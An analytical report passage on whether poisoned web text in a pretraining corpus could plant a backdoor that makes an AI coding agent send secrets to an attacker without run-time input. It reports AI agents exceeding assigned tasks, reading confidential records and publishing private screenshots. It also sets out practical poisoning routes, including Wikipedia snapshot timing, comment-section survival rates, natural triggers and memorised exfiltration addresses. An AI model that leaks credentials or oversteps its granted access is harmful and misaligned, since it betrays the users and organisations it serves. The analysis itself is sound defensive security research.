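# Data Exfiltration Through Pretraining Data: Whether a Trained-In Backdoor Could Leak Secrets Without Outside Input

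## Backdoors, data poisoning and how an AI agent can leak data

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of documents, called its corpus, most of which developers copy from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so anyone can in principle add to what a future model learns from. Security researchers call this data poisoning when someone does it to change how the trained model behaves.

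The damage from a model that only writes text is limited to bad text. But companies now connect models to tools, so that the output runs commands, reads files or sends messages. Such a system is called an agent, and agents often run on systems that hold passwords, customer records and unreleased code. In security, sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Could text planted on the web teach a model to exfiltrate data to an outsider months later, without any input from the outsider at that time?

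### The training stages and who can reach them

Language models process text as tokens, short chunks that are often a whole common word and sometimes part of a rare one. Developers measure the size of a training corpus in tokens, and researchers measure the amount of poisoned data the same way.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of the corpus and predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right token slightly more likely. It repeats this across the entire corpus. Nobody labels the documents as true or false, friendly or hostile, so the model learns to predict every page in the same way, whoever wrote it.

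Many developers keep their training corpora private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The pretraining corpus holds 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and code from GitHub about 7%. Outsiders can publish in most of those places. Two shorter stages follow. The first, "midtraining", uses 100 billion tokens that the team picked to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The second uses a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to accustom the model to long documents. Selected Common Crawl pages also make up 22.5% of the midtraining mix.

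Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but has had little training as an assistant. Post-training teaches it to act as one. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns which of two answers people (or another model) would prefer. *From Tokens To Agents*, a 2026 guide for researchers, describes the classic version, in which a separate reward model learns to predict human rankings and training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well. Olmo 3 uses a newer method, direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. It ends with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the score on each attempt guides the next adjustment to its weights. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days spent on Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

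Some of these stages are much easier for an attacker to reach than others. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, treat the public web as easy for an adversary to manipulate. They note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers have studied much less how practical that would be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, that developers may deliberately collect post-training data from large numbers of people. Even so, an attacker on post-training generally needs to be an employee, contractor or data supplier, while an attacker on pretraining needs a page that the crawler finds and the filters keep.

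Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders, but it is also the earliest. Anything an outsider plants there has to survive all the later training, none of which the outsider controls.

### Triggers and payloads

A backdoor is a learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs. What the model then does is called the payload. An attacker needs the behaviour to stay hidden because the developer would notice if poisoning changed the model's behaviour all the time.

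*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example of a backdoor. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the experimenter puts an odd two-word phrase before the question and changes the target answer to agree with the user. After training, the model answers "Lima" when a user suggests Quito, but answers "Quito" if the phrase comes before the question.

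The idea predates chatbots. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on the subject, traces it to BadNets, an experiment with image classifiers. The classifiers did well on test images but mislabelled a stop sign when a simple visual mark appeared on it. Ordinary tests missed the flaw because their images did not carry the mark.

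For data theft, the source of the trigger matters a great deal. An attacker-supplied trigger, such as a meaningless phrase, will not appear by accident, so someone must get it in front of the deployed model, perhaps by placing it on a web page that the agent will read. A naturally occurring trigger is something the victim provides unknowingly, such as a file name, a kind of request, a date or a piece of installed software. Image researchers have also built backdoors with naturally occurring triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a red car in a photograph, which nobody has to tamper with.

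Backdoors differ from prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in text that a deployed model reads while working. For example, a web page might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward its user's files. This can work because, as NIST explains, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. With a backdoor, the behaviour is already in the weights, so the input needs to contain only the trigger rather than the whole instruction. An attacker can combine the two by injecting a trigger. But if the trigger occurs naturally, the attacker doesn't need to inject anything, and a filter that scans incoming text for hostile instructions won't find any.

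### Three ways to install a backdoor

In the first route, the attacker publishes poisoned text and waits for a model to be pretrained on it. They do not control which model that is, the other training data, the order in which the documents appear, or post-training.

Poisoning the fine-tuning data is more direct. The attacker slips examples into the much smaller dataset that teaches a model how to respond, and those examples can show the payload in nearly the form the deployed model will use. This requires access to the developer's data, but the attacker can instead fine-tune a public model and offer it to others as a useful product.

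An attacker who has the model can also change its weights directly instead of poisoning its training data. Reese and colleagues list this method separately from data poisoning, along with a rarer one that alters the model's architecture. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, which requires control of some training data, from model poisoning, which requires control of the model's parameters.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes what an attacker who runs the training optimises. One term preserves normal behaviour on clean inputs, a second enforces the payload on triggered inputs, and a coefficient sets how strongly the second term counts. An attacker who only posts text on the web can't set this coefficient. A successful fine-tuning attack therefore shows that a model can carry a given behaviour, but not that web text could have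 put it there.

### How text becomes action

A language model on its own only outputs tokens. It becomes an agent when combined with a second piece of software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness. The harness sends the model a prompt, checks the reply for a tool request, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the task is done, often with no person approving each step.

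Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant why a program can no longer upload files to the company's cloud storage. The assistant can read the project's files and make network requests.

1. The model replies with a request to open the program's configuration file. The harness opens it and copies the contents into the model's input. They include an access key, a long string that works like a password for the storage service.
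2. The model replies with a network request that uses the key, to check whether the service still accepts it. The harness sends the request.
3. The service answers that the key has expired, and the model tells the developer.

Nothing has gone wrong so far. Now suppose that the model carries a backdoor, that its trigger is some ordinary feature of the project, and that the key is still valid. The steps look almost the same, except that one request goes to an address the attacker controls and the key goes with it. The model has not broken into anything. The developer granted both permissions, and the job needed both. (Private data and a way to send it out are two of the three conditions that the programmer Simon Willison names for data theft by an agent; the third is exposure to untrusted content.)

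The attacker in this story could write the poisoned data without knowing the key, which may not have existed yet, but the model had to have learned where to send the key. Because nobody supplies input at run time, the destination has to come from training or from something in the victim's environment that the attacker could predict.

### A different leak from memorised training data

Most writing about language models and privacy is about memorisation. Models memorise parts of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes recover a record with the right queries. In the coding example, by contrast, the secret was never in the training data. The model accesses it after deployment and sends it to the attacker, who doesn't need to query the model. NIST counts attacks on either training data or sensitive information that a model accesses in use as privacy compromises.

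Defences against memorisation don't work well against this kind of leak. Ettinger and colleagues screened their academic PDFs for sensitive personal information, such as government identity numbers and login details, and removed 4.9% of the documents at that step. Differential privacy limits how much a model's output can reveal about any single training record. Even if done perfectly, neither method would make the access key safer, because the key is not in the training data.

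### Measuring an attack

The poison rate is the share of training tokens that comes from poisoned documents. In the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total, which is a poison rate of 0.00016%. For their smallest model, which trained on far less text, the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens.

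Rates can mislead in either direction. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, a rate as low as 0.1% would mean 5.9 billion tokens, or roughly 3.5 million documents of that average length. It helps to know the number of documents as well as the percentage.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears. It means little without the results of untriggered tests. In the Peru example, a working backdoor has a success rate near 100%, while accuracy on clean questions stays at about 88%. Souly and colleagues also test inputs that resemble the trigger without matching it, to see how precisely the backdoor fires. Studies differ in what they count as the payload appearing. Most count an attack as successful if the model writes a harmful command, even if a firewall would have blocked it.

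A low success rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because an agent may meet its trigger many times and a stolen key needs stealing only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a backdoor succeeds in 2% of attempts (*p* = 2%) and there are 32 attempts (*k* = 32), the chance that every attempt fails is 0.98^32, or about 0.52. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 48%.

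The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but real prompts don't meet these assumptions. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a paper on attempts to talk models out of their safety rules, gives every query its own success probability and assumes independence only between repeated tries at the same query. If two out of 100 prompts always set off the payload and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is again 2%. But after 32 tries at each prompt, the share with at least one success is still 2%, not the 48% the formula gives. For a given average, unequal odds can only lower this share, so the formula gives an upper limit.

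Repeated attempts can succeed much less often than the per-attempt rate suggests. In one setting of a pretraining experiment on agents that run commands, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a success rate of 1.8% per attempt and 10.5% over 32 attempts. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the rate over 32 attempts would have been about 44%. Most of the successes probably came from a minority of prompts. If so, an attacker gains less from one developer repeating the same request than from many developers making different ones, and a tester who reruns a handful of prompts thousands of times could miss the backdoor.

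## The argument that training data is itself an untrusted input

Willison (2025), who coined the term "prompt injection", warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that attackers can easily use it to steal data from an agent that combines three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Even the ability to load an image from the web meets the third condition, because the agent can write stolen text into the image's address, and whoever runs that server can read it. Willison thinks filters that catch 95% of attacks are not good enough, and advises people to avoid the combination altogether.

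A company might follow this advice by letting its agent read only the company's own documents. The agent could then hold passwords and use the network, because no outsider's text would reach it.

But outsiders' text may have already reached the model during pretraining. Willison counts as untrusted content any mechanism by which an attacker's text "could become available to your LLM". Read literally, that includes a web page in the training corpus. On that reading, the company's agent meets all three conditions even if it reads nothing hostile while running. Every other agent built on a web-trained model would also meet the untrusted-content condition, so the rule would forbid giving any of them both secrets and a way to send them out. That would rule out most coding assistants.

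The literal reading applies the rule well beyond the problem Willison wrote it for. An injected instruction sits in the model's input, perhaps among a handful of other documents, and can specify the exact file the attacker wants. A page in a pretraining corpus is one of billions, and all that remains of it in the deployed model is whatever small change it made to the weights. Whether such changes can lead to a theft depends on a long chain of events.

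### Earlier versions of the worry

Programmers knew of a similar problem long before language models. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described how to hide a flaw in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it recognised the source code of the Unix login command and made the command accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source code and put both alterations back in. After compiling this version once, an attacker could delete the suspicious lines from the source code, and the compiler would still insert the flaw.

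The comparison to Thompson's compiler fits best for a company that downloads a model without its training data. The weights can contain a backdoor that no document the company has would reveal. The comparison fits the developer less well, because the poisoned text stays in the corpus, where someone could in principle find it. An outsider who posts web pages also has much less control than Thompson, who could alter the compiler directly and check that the change worked.

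The blog post *The near-infinite attack vectors of AI* (Breunig, 2023) applies the idea to web text. It starts from "trap tokens", unique phrases that a songwriter could put in lyrics to prove later that a model had trained on them, much as mapmakers add invented streets to catch copyists. Someone could also plant phrases or associations, for example on websites built for crawlers to find, to manipulate the model once it was in use. Breunig called this "Post-Training Suggestion", after post-hypnotic suggestion. (Here "post-training" means after all training, not the post-training stage.) Breunig expected the results to be "inconsistent, imprecise, and delayed", since an attacker couldn't check them until the next model came out, and thought the method would suit a worker inside an AI company better than an outsider. Breunig considered the attack a curiosity in 2023, given what people then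 used language models for, but agents with passwords and network access make it a more practical concern.

### Six links

Six things have to happen for planted text to lead to a theft without further help from the attacker. The percentages here are invented to show how the argument works, and they describe one company using one model for a year.

1. **Planted text enters the corpus.** The crawler copies the attacker's pages and the developer's filters keep enough of them. (50%)
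2. **The model learns the rule.** Training on those pages leaves a working connection between the trigger and the action. (50%)
3. **The rule survives post-training.** The developer turns the model into a helpful agent without erasing the connection. (40%)
4. **The trigger occurs without an attacker.** Something in the company's ordinary work sets it off. (80%)
5. **The agent holds secrets and has a route out.** It needs both at the moment the trigger occurs. (50%)
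6. **Nobody notices.** No person or monitoring program stops the transfer. (50%)

Multiplying the six factors gives 2%. Halving any one halves the result, and a defender who reduces one to zero stops the attack.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier links have held. Multiplying separate averages can give a badly wrong result. Suppose the trigger occurs in 10% of an agent's sessions, and 10% of sessions involve both a password and a network connection. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in 1% of sessions. But if an attacker chooses a trigger that appears mainly alongside passwords, the overlap might be nearly 10%. Making one link more likely can also make another less likely. A common trigger gives the model more chances to leak, but it also gives testers more chances to see a leak. And a developer who screens the corpus carefully probably tests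 the finished model carefully too, so the defences at different links may tend to succeed or fail together.

There is also a difference between one company and many. Links 1 to 3 depend on how the developer trained the model, so they hold or fail for all its users at once. With the invented numbers, they hold with probability 10%. Links 4 to 6 get a new chance at each company and hold there with probability 20%. If 20 companies use the model, someone who treated each company's 2% as independent would put the chance of at least one theft at 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The correct figure is 10% × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 9.9%, and adding more companies can't raise it above 10%. In the bad case, however, about four of the 20 companies lose data from the same cause. (This assumes that the companies' luck is independent once the model has the backdoor. If one of them noticed and warned the rest,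 the others would do better.)

An outside attacker has little control over the first half of the chain. For this reason, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, calls pretraining poisoning a "spray and pray" operation.

Recent cases suggest that Link 6 may not be the weakest, even though security teams watch for data leaving a network. According to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* (2026), AI developers told India's computer emergency team that their agents had gone beyond assigned tasks and accessed confidential records at Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed, and the developers found every case in their own internal reviews. Because the cases all come from developers' disclosures, they provide little evidence of how often victims do notice. The agents also came from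 outside, whereas a backdoored agent would already have permission to be there. I expect this would make its activity harder to spot, but these cases did not test that.

### What "no outside input" can mean

How much outside input an attack needs depends on its trigger. Any string the attacker supplies is outside input, even a short one. In one version of the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the trigger is a run of rare characters that the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read. An agent that reads only trusted documents should never encounter it, so Willison's rule still protects that agent. A string stored on the victim's own machine is also outside input if the attacker put it there. Banerjee and Aarne imagine such a case, in which an intelligence service's insiders slip a passphrase into a company's files.

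The trigger can instead be ordinary content already on the victim's machine. Hu and colleagues also trained models to react to folder paths containing a particular company's name, and these paths reached the agent in the user's own request. Willison's rule, as usually interpreted, gives no protection here, because the agent is reading what its owner wants it to read. An attacker can also roughly target a company or industry by choosing trigger words that rarely appear elsewhere.

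A trigger based on the state of the deployment depends even less on the contents of the victim's files. It might be a date, the length of a conversation or the presence of a certain tool, and researchers have fine-tuned models to respond to conditions like these. Each relies on a difference between testing and real use. Testing ends before the date arrives, test conversations are often short, and a test environment may have no working email. Attackers can also combine conditions. In a scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, a coding agent misbehaves only when it detects both an American codebase and a name that would not appear in a laboratory's tests.

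Finally, an attacker could omit the trigger and have the model leak whatever it can, whenever it can. Link 4 would then hold automatically, but link 6 would probably fail first. Banerjee and Aarne make the same point about political bias, which evaluators can find just by asking repeatedly. If a model leaked data in 1% of all sessions, a developer who logged network traffic from 1,000 test sessions would expect to see about ten leaks. The model would still need a secret to steal and a tool to send it with, so a test that lacks either will find nothing.

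In every version of the attack without an attacker-supplied string, the model generally has to reproduce the destination address exactly from its weights. A web address is arbitrary, so the model can't work it out by reasoning, and one wrong character sends the data to the wrong place or nowhere. An attacker who plants a string on a web page can avoid this problem by putting the address next to the string.

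This is a burden for the attacker, who must control the address before the developer collects the corpus and keep it for the months or years until a model is in use. They can't change it once the corpus is collected. The address also appears in the poisoned documents, possibly in plain view, and is the same for every victim, so a single discovery could let everyone block it.

Hu and colleagues' design eases this burden somewhat. Their models learn to download and run a script from a fixed address, and the attacker can rewrite that script at any time. The script is technically outside input, but it arrives only after the model has acted.

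Network rules can also catch a memorised address. Willison (2026) describes a web tool in Anthropic's Claude that opens only addresses the user typed or a companion tool returned. An address that came only from the weights would fail that check, although Willison was reporting a hole that Ayush Paul had found in the design.

The exception is data that the agent publishes where anyone can see it. A trained-in tendency to post publicly is then enough to leak it, as long as the attacker knows where to look.

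### Knowledge and the disposition to act

One could accept all of this and still doubt link 2. A model trained on thousands of crime novels can describe a burglary, but nobody concludes that it will commit one. A model trained on pages about agents sending keys to some address could likewise repeat the claim without acting on it. On this view, a disposition to act comes from post-training, which the outsider can't reach.

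This objection matters most for secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, defines a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has deliberately caused to advance a particular actor's interests without telling its operators, auditors or users. An earlier LessWrong post, *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* (2025), rates pretraining poisoning as a low-plausibility way to create one, because the attacker can see little of what happens in training and later stages may remove the loyalty by accident. A model partway through pretraining may also be too limited to adopt a sophisticated goal. The post estimates, with low confidence, that such a goal might take a hundred times as much poisoned data as a simple backdoor, perhaps 0.01% of the corpus, which might be easy to catch.

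According to the same post, however, pretraining poisoning could probably install basic backdoors, and this leak is much closer to a basic backdoor than to a loyalty. The 2026 agenda distinguishes between the range of situations in which a model acts on the attacker's behalf and the range of actions it can take. Both ranges are broad for a model that looks for any opportunity to help a foreign government, and narrow for one that sends a file's contents to one address when it encounters one kind of folder. The narrow behavior doesn't require the model to have any information about who benefits or any goal of helping them.

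I think this answers much of the objection, but not all of it. A useful theft requires some judgement about what to take. Ordinary training probably supplies much of that judgement, since a coding agent has to recognise an access key to do its job. But Hu and colleagues' models only had to reproduce a fixed command, so their experiment does not show that poisoned pretraining data can teach a model to write a command suited to the system it finds. A fixed command that downloads the attacker's script avoids this problem, because the script can do the searching.

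There is also direct evidence that text about AI behaviour affects what models choose to do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For some models they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations. They then gave each model a situation and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which might involve deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model without these documents chose the bad action 45% of the time. The rate rose to 51% with documents about bad behaviour and fell to 9% with documents about good behaviour.

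So pretraining text can change more than what a model knows, at least on multiple-choice questions. But the results are much weaker in the direction an attacker would want. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference on questions about situations that the synthetic documents didn't cover, where the rate stayed at 40%. After post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct, although they also report that some other ways of adding such documents did leave a lasting increase. The dose was also very large, at more than five billion tokens.

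A narrow rule might survive post-training better than a general tendency to behave badly, because post-training data contains many examples that teach against deception but probably none about what to do when a certain folder name appears. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation: documents that only stated a rule in ordinary prose led the finished agents to act on it, and worked better than sample conversations. These results are the strongest reason to doubt that what a model knows can be sharply separated from what it is disposed to do.

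Even if the distinction were sharp, planted knowledge could still help an attacker who also had access to post-training. The 2026 agenda warns that an attack split between pretraining and post-training might look innocent at each stage. But this attacker would have more access than an outsider who only publishes web pages.

### Leaks with no attacker

Agents already leak private data without anyone poisoning them. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes an investigation by the security firm Glow Labs. Developers at more than 300 organisations had asked coding agents to show that user interface changes worked. GitHub accepts image uploads for code reviews only through a browser, and the agents worked from a command line, so some posted the screenshots in public repositories instead. The images included customer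 billing records and unreleased features. Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a test version of Minesweeper, and the agent created a public repository for two screenshots.

An ordinary request combined with an obstacle was enough here, without anyone planting anything. The case also shows how link 6 can hold. At one manufacturer, the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted to the employee's personal account, outside the company's GitHub organisation, and the security team missed it. The images were still online when Glow Labs got in touch. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method for reuse within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

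These leaks made data public but didn't deliver it to anyone in particular. A case from November 2024, described in *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to targeted delivery. A user asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token on the trading site pump.fun, which offered no official interface for programs. ChatGPT wrote code that sent the private key of the user's wallet to a scammer's address. The user debugged the script over several rounds, ran it, and lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes.

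Chen and colleagues present the case as an example of a model learning scam content from its training data and reproducing it. The scammers had spread documentation for their service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that developers use. Although they were attackers, there was apparently no backdoor in the usual sense, because the model recommended a service that its sources described as genuine. The trigger was an ordinary request, and the destination was a fixed address. A person ran the code in this case, but an agent could have run it without human involvement.

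The case also weakens Banerjee and Aarne's reason for doubting that criminals will tamper with models, which is that ordinary theft pays better for less effort. These scammers could use the same pages to deceive people directly, so misleading a model that learned from them would take no extra effort.

A leak to a particular outsider could even happen without bad intent. For example, a tutorial might send error reports to a demonstration server, and a model trained on it might later copy the address into a real company's program. The server's owner would then receive that company's error reports, which might contain passwords. The company's network logs would look much the same as if someone had planned the leak.

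## Measurements of how planted text reaches a training corpus

Most studies of data poisoning assume that the attacker can alter the training data, then measure the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) instead studied whether an outsider can get anything into a large dataset. They found two ways, one for image datasets and one for Wikipedia.

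### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Publishers of large image datasets often release only a list of web addresses with captions, because distributing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Anyone who trains on the dataset has to download the images from those addresses, sometimes years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what the next downloader receives. Carlini and colleagues priced the expired domains in ten datasets and found that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each. They bought a few domains per dataset, served only error pages and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

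The method doesn't apply directly to language models, because Common Crawl saves each page when its crawler visits. Someone who buys the domain afterwards can't change the saved copy and has to wait for another crawl.

Wikipedia periodically publishes snapshots of its articles, which developers use as training data. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit copied into a snapshot stays there permanently. In 2022 the English snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in order of their ID numbers, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when each article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They used these predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverse bad edits to estimate, for each article, the chance that a planted edit would still be there at the snapshot. They counted the chance as zero if the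 edit might arrive too late. With the best timing, the chance averaged 6.5% across English articles. For other languages, the average ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

These estimates are conservative in assuming only one attempt per article. But they leave out Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on vandals' IP addresses, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would reach 6.5%.

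Both openings have since narrowed. Six of the image datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does, so a downloader can reject replacements. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared have no such hashes. Checking hashes also rejects images with harmless changes. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their originals.

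The Wikimedia Foundation stopped producing mid-month snapshots of Wikipedia in January 2026, according to its public task tracker entry *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). It also released snapshots made by a new process, which the 6.5% estimate does not describe. But the articles-only file still comes from the old system, and staff had no plans to remove it. An attacker therefore has half as many chances a year, though each may be as easy to time as before.

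### Comments on ordinary web pages

Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern corpus. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied comment sections, which let strangers add text to a much wider range of websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for comment sections. Without posting anything on live sites, they then replaced real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the open tools that prepared Olmo 3's corpus.

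At the rates they measured, a million crawled pages would fare as follows:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 1,300 |

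Text extraction reduces a web page to plain text by discarding menus, code and other clutter. The three filters after it together keep 5.5% of pages, so the chance that a random crawled page ends up carrying a planted comment into the corpus is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

(Graf and colleagues give 0.15% in their introduction.) The filter rates look realistic, since the first two filters kept about 12% of pages here, and Ettinger and colleagues report that the first filters in the real Olmo 3 pipeline kept about 15% of documents (38.7 billion of 252.6 billion).

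The filters score whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, which Graf and colleagues do not consider meaningfully different from 5.5%. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to install a simple backdoor. An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get that many through. *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) reports 2.16 billion pages in the crawl, so the attacker would have to try roughly one page in 11,000.

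Posting the comments could take much less work than this suggests, because more than 180,000 of those pages have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need only 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300 comments. The 3.4% share of pages with comments is uncertain. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues count 372,883 pages with comments in 100 of the crawl's 100,000 files, which would be about 17% of the pages in an average sample of that size. A higher share would make suitable pages easier to find but would not change the number of comments needed.

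The calculation leaves out other obstacles. Only 23% of the comment pages in that appendix accept posts without an account. The simulation also didn't include moderators or spam filters, and if those removed nine comments in ten, the attacker would need 63,000. The crawler also has to visit after the comment is posted, and 783 million of the December pages were at addresses that Common Crawl had never visited before.

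The most serious doubt is whether 250 comments would be enough. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' largest experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would supply only 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. Matching that amount would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and so more than 200,000 posted ones, even with no moderation. Automated software could still post that many, but doing so unnoticed would be much harder.

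Graf and colleagues also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus, which is 0.067%. The comparison shows how large the opportunity is, but no single attacker would use all of it, because reaching 0.13% of the December crawl would mean commenting on every page that allows it, about 73 million pages. The percentages also have different bases, since the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages and the 0.067% is a share of documents in the corpus. The 6.5% of Wikipedia articles that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could alter would be about 0.004% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus.

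### Other pipelines, and text already in the archive

All the survival rates in this calculation come from one developer's pipeline, and another pipeline could give a very different answer. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same web pages through three common text-extraction tools and then applied identical filters. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, 61% survived with only one. They recommend combining the tools' output, which yields up to 71% more text. A developer who did this would presumably keep more planted text too.

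Some people already plant text to interfere with AI training. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced where that text goes. One tool, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers fluent prose and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, traps them in an endless maze of nonsense pages. Neither is meant to install a backdoor, but text planted to install one would take the same route. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from these two tools and a home-made trap.

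How much of Poison Fountain's prose passed filtering depended heavily on the pipeline. When Zhang and colleagues reproduced the filters behind three public corpora, 0.1% of the prose passed DCLM's filters, 13.0% passed FineWeb's and 50.8% passed C4's. Of Poison Fountain's code, 93.6% passed the filters built for the StarCoder2 code model, almost the same as the 95.0% for ordinary code from GitHub. Someone would first have to upload the code to a public repository, since StarCoder2's training data comes from there. For an attacker interested in coding agents, repositories might be a more reliable route than blog comments.

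Zhang and colleagues also checked a finished corpus, FineWeb. Two of the 2025 crawls behind it contained 36 Nepenthes pages, one of which was in the released version. The reproduced filters kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, and at that rate about one of the 36 would be kept. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that simulated filtering can give roughly accurate results.

There is little sign so far of anyone planting instructions through comments on a large scale. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for instructions aimed at AI systems and confirmed 12,075 on 9,676 pages. Only 220 came from users' comments and posts, and site operators had written most of the rest. The operators put 5,408 of theirs in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page. Those would not normally reach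 a training corpus, because text extraction works on the page itself. But the search relied on known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed a poisoned comment in ordinary prose.

The leading AI companies don't publish what their crawlers collect or how they filter it, so 0.13% could be far too high or far too low for their models.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

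Graf and colleagues found that advertising doesn't work for planting text in Common Crawl, though it looks like an even easier way to put text on other people's websites, since anyone can buy it. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, and none contained a text advertisement. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement arrives only when a visitor's browser runs the page's code, and Common Crawl does not run it.

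Some crawlers run such code, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 pages with one that does. Most of the slots then filled, but 76% of them held the advertisement in a sealed frame whose contents are not part of the page's own text. Another 5.6% put text on the page, but none of it came from advertisers; it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them, which can remove certain kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on pages that had already passed the filters. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. A nonsense trigger survived in 6.7%, while the harmful answer it was meant to unlock survived in 70%. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3%.

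An attack that depends on a meaningless trigger phrase would probably fail against a developer who rewrites all the training text, because rewriting would remove the trigger and the model would learn only the payload. A trigger that occurs naturally in plain prose, such as a company's name, might survive rewriting about as well as the claims about products did. Graf and colleagues did not test web addresses, which a data-stealing backdoor usually needs to reproduce exactly. A rewriting model might copy an address exactly or drop it as clutter.

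### Whether planted comments change a model

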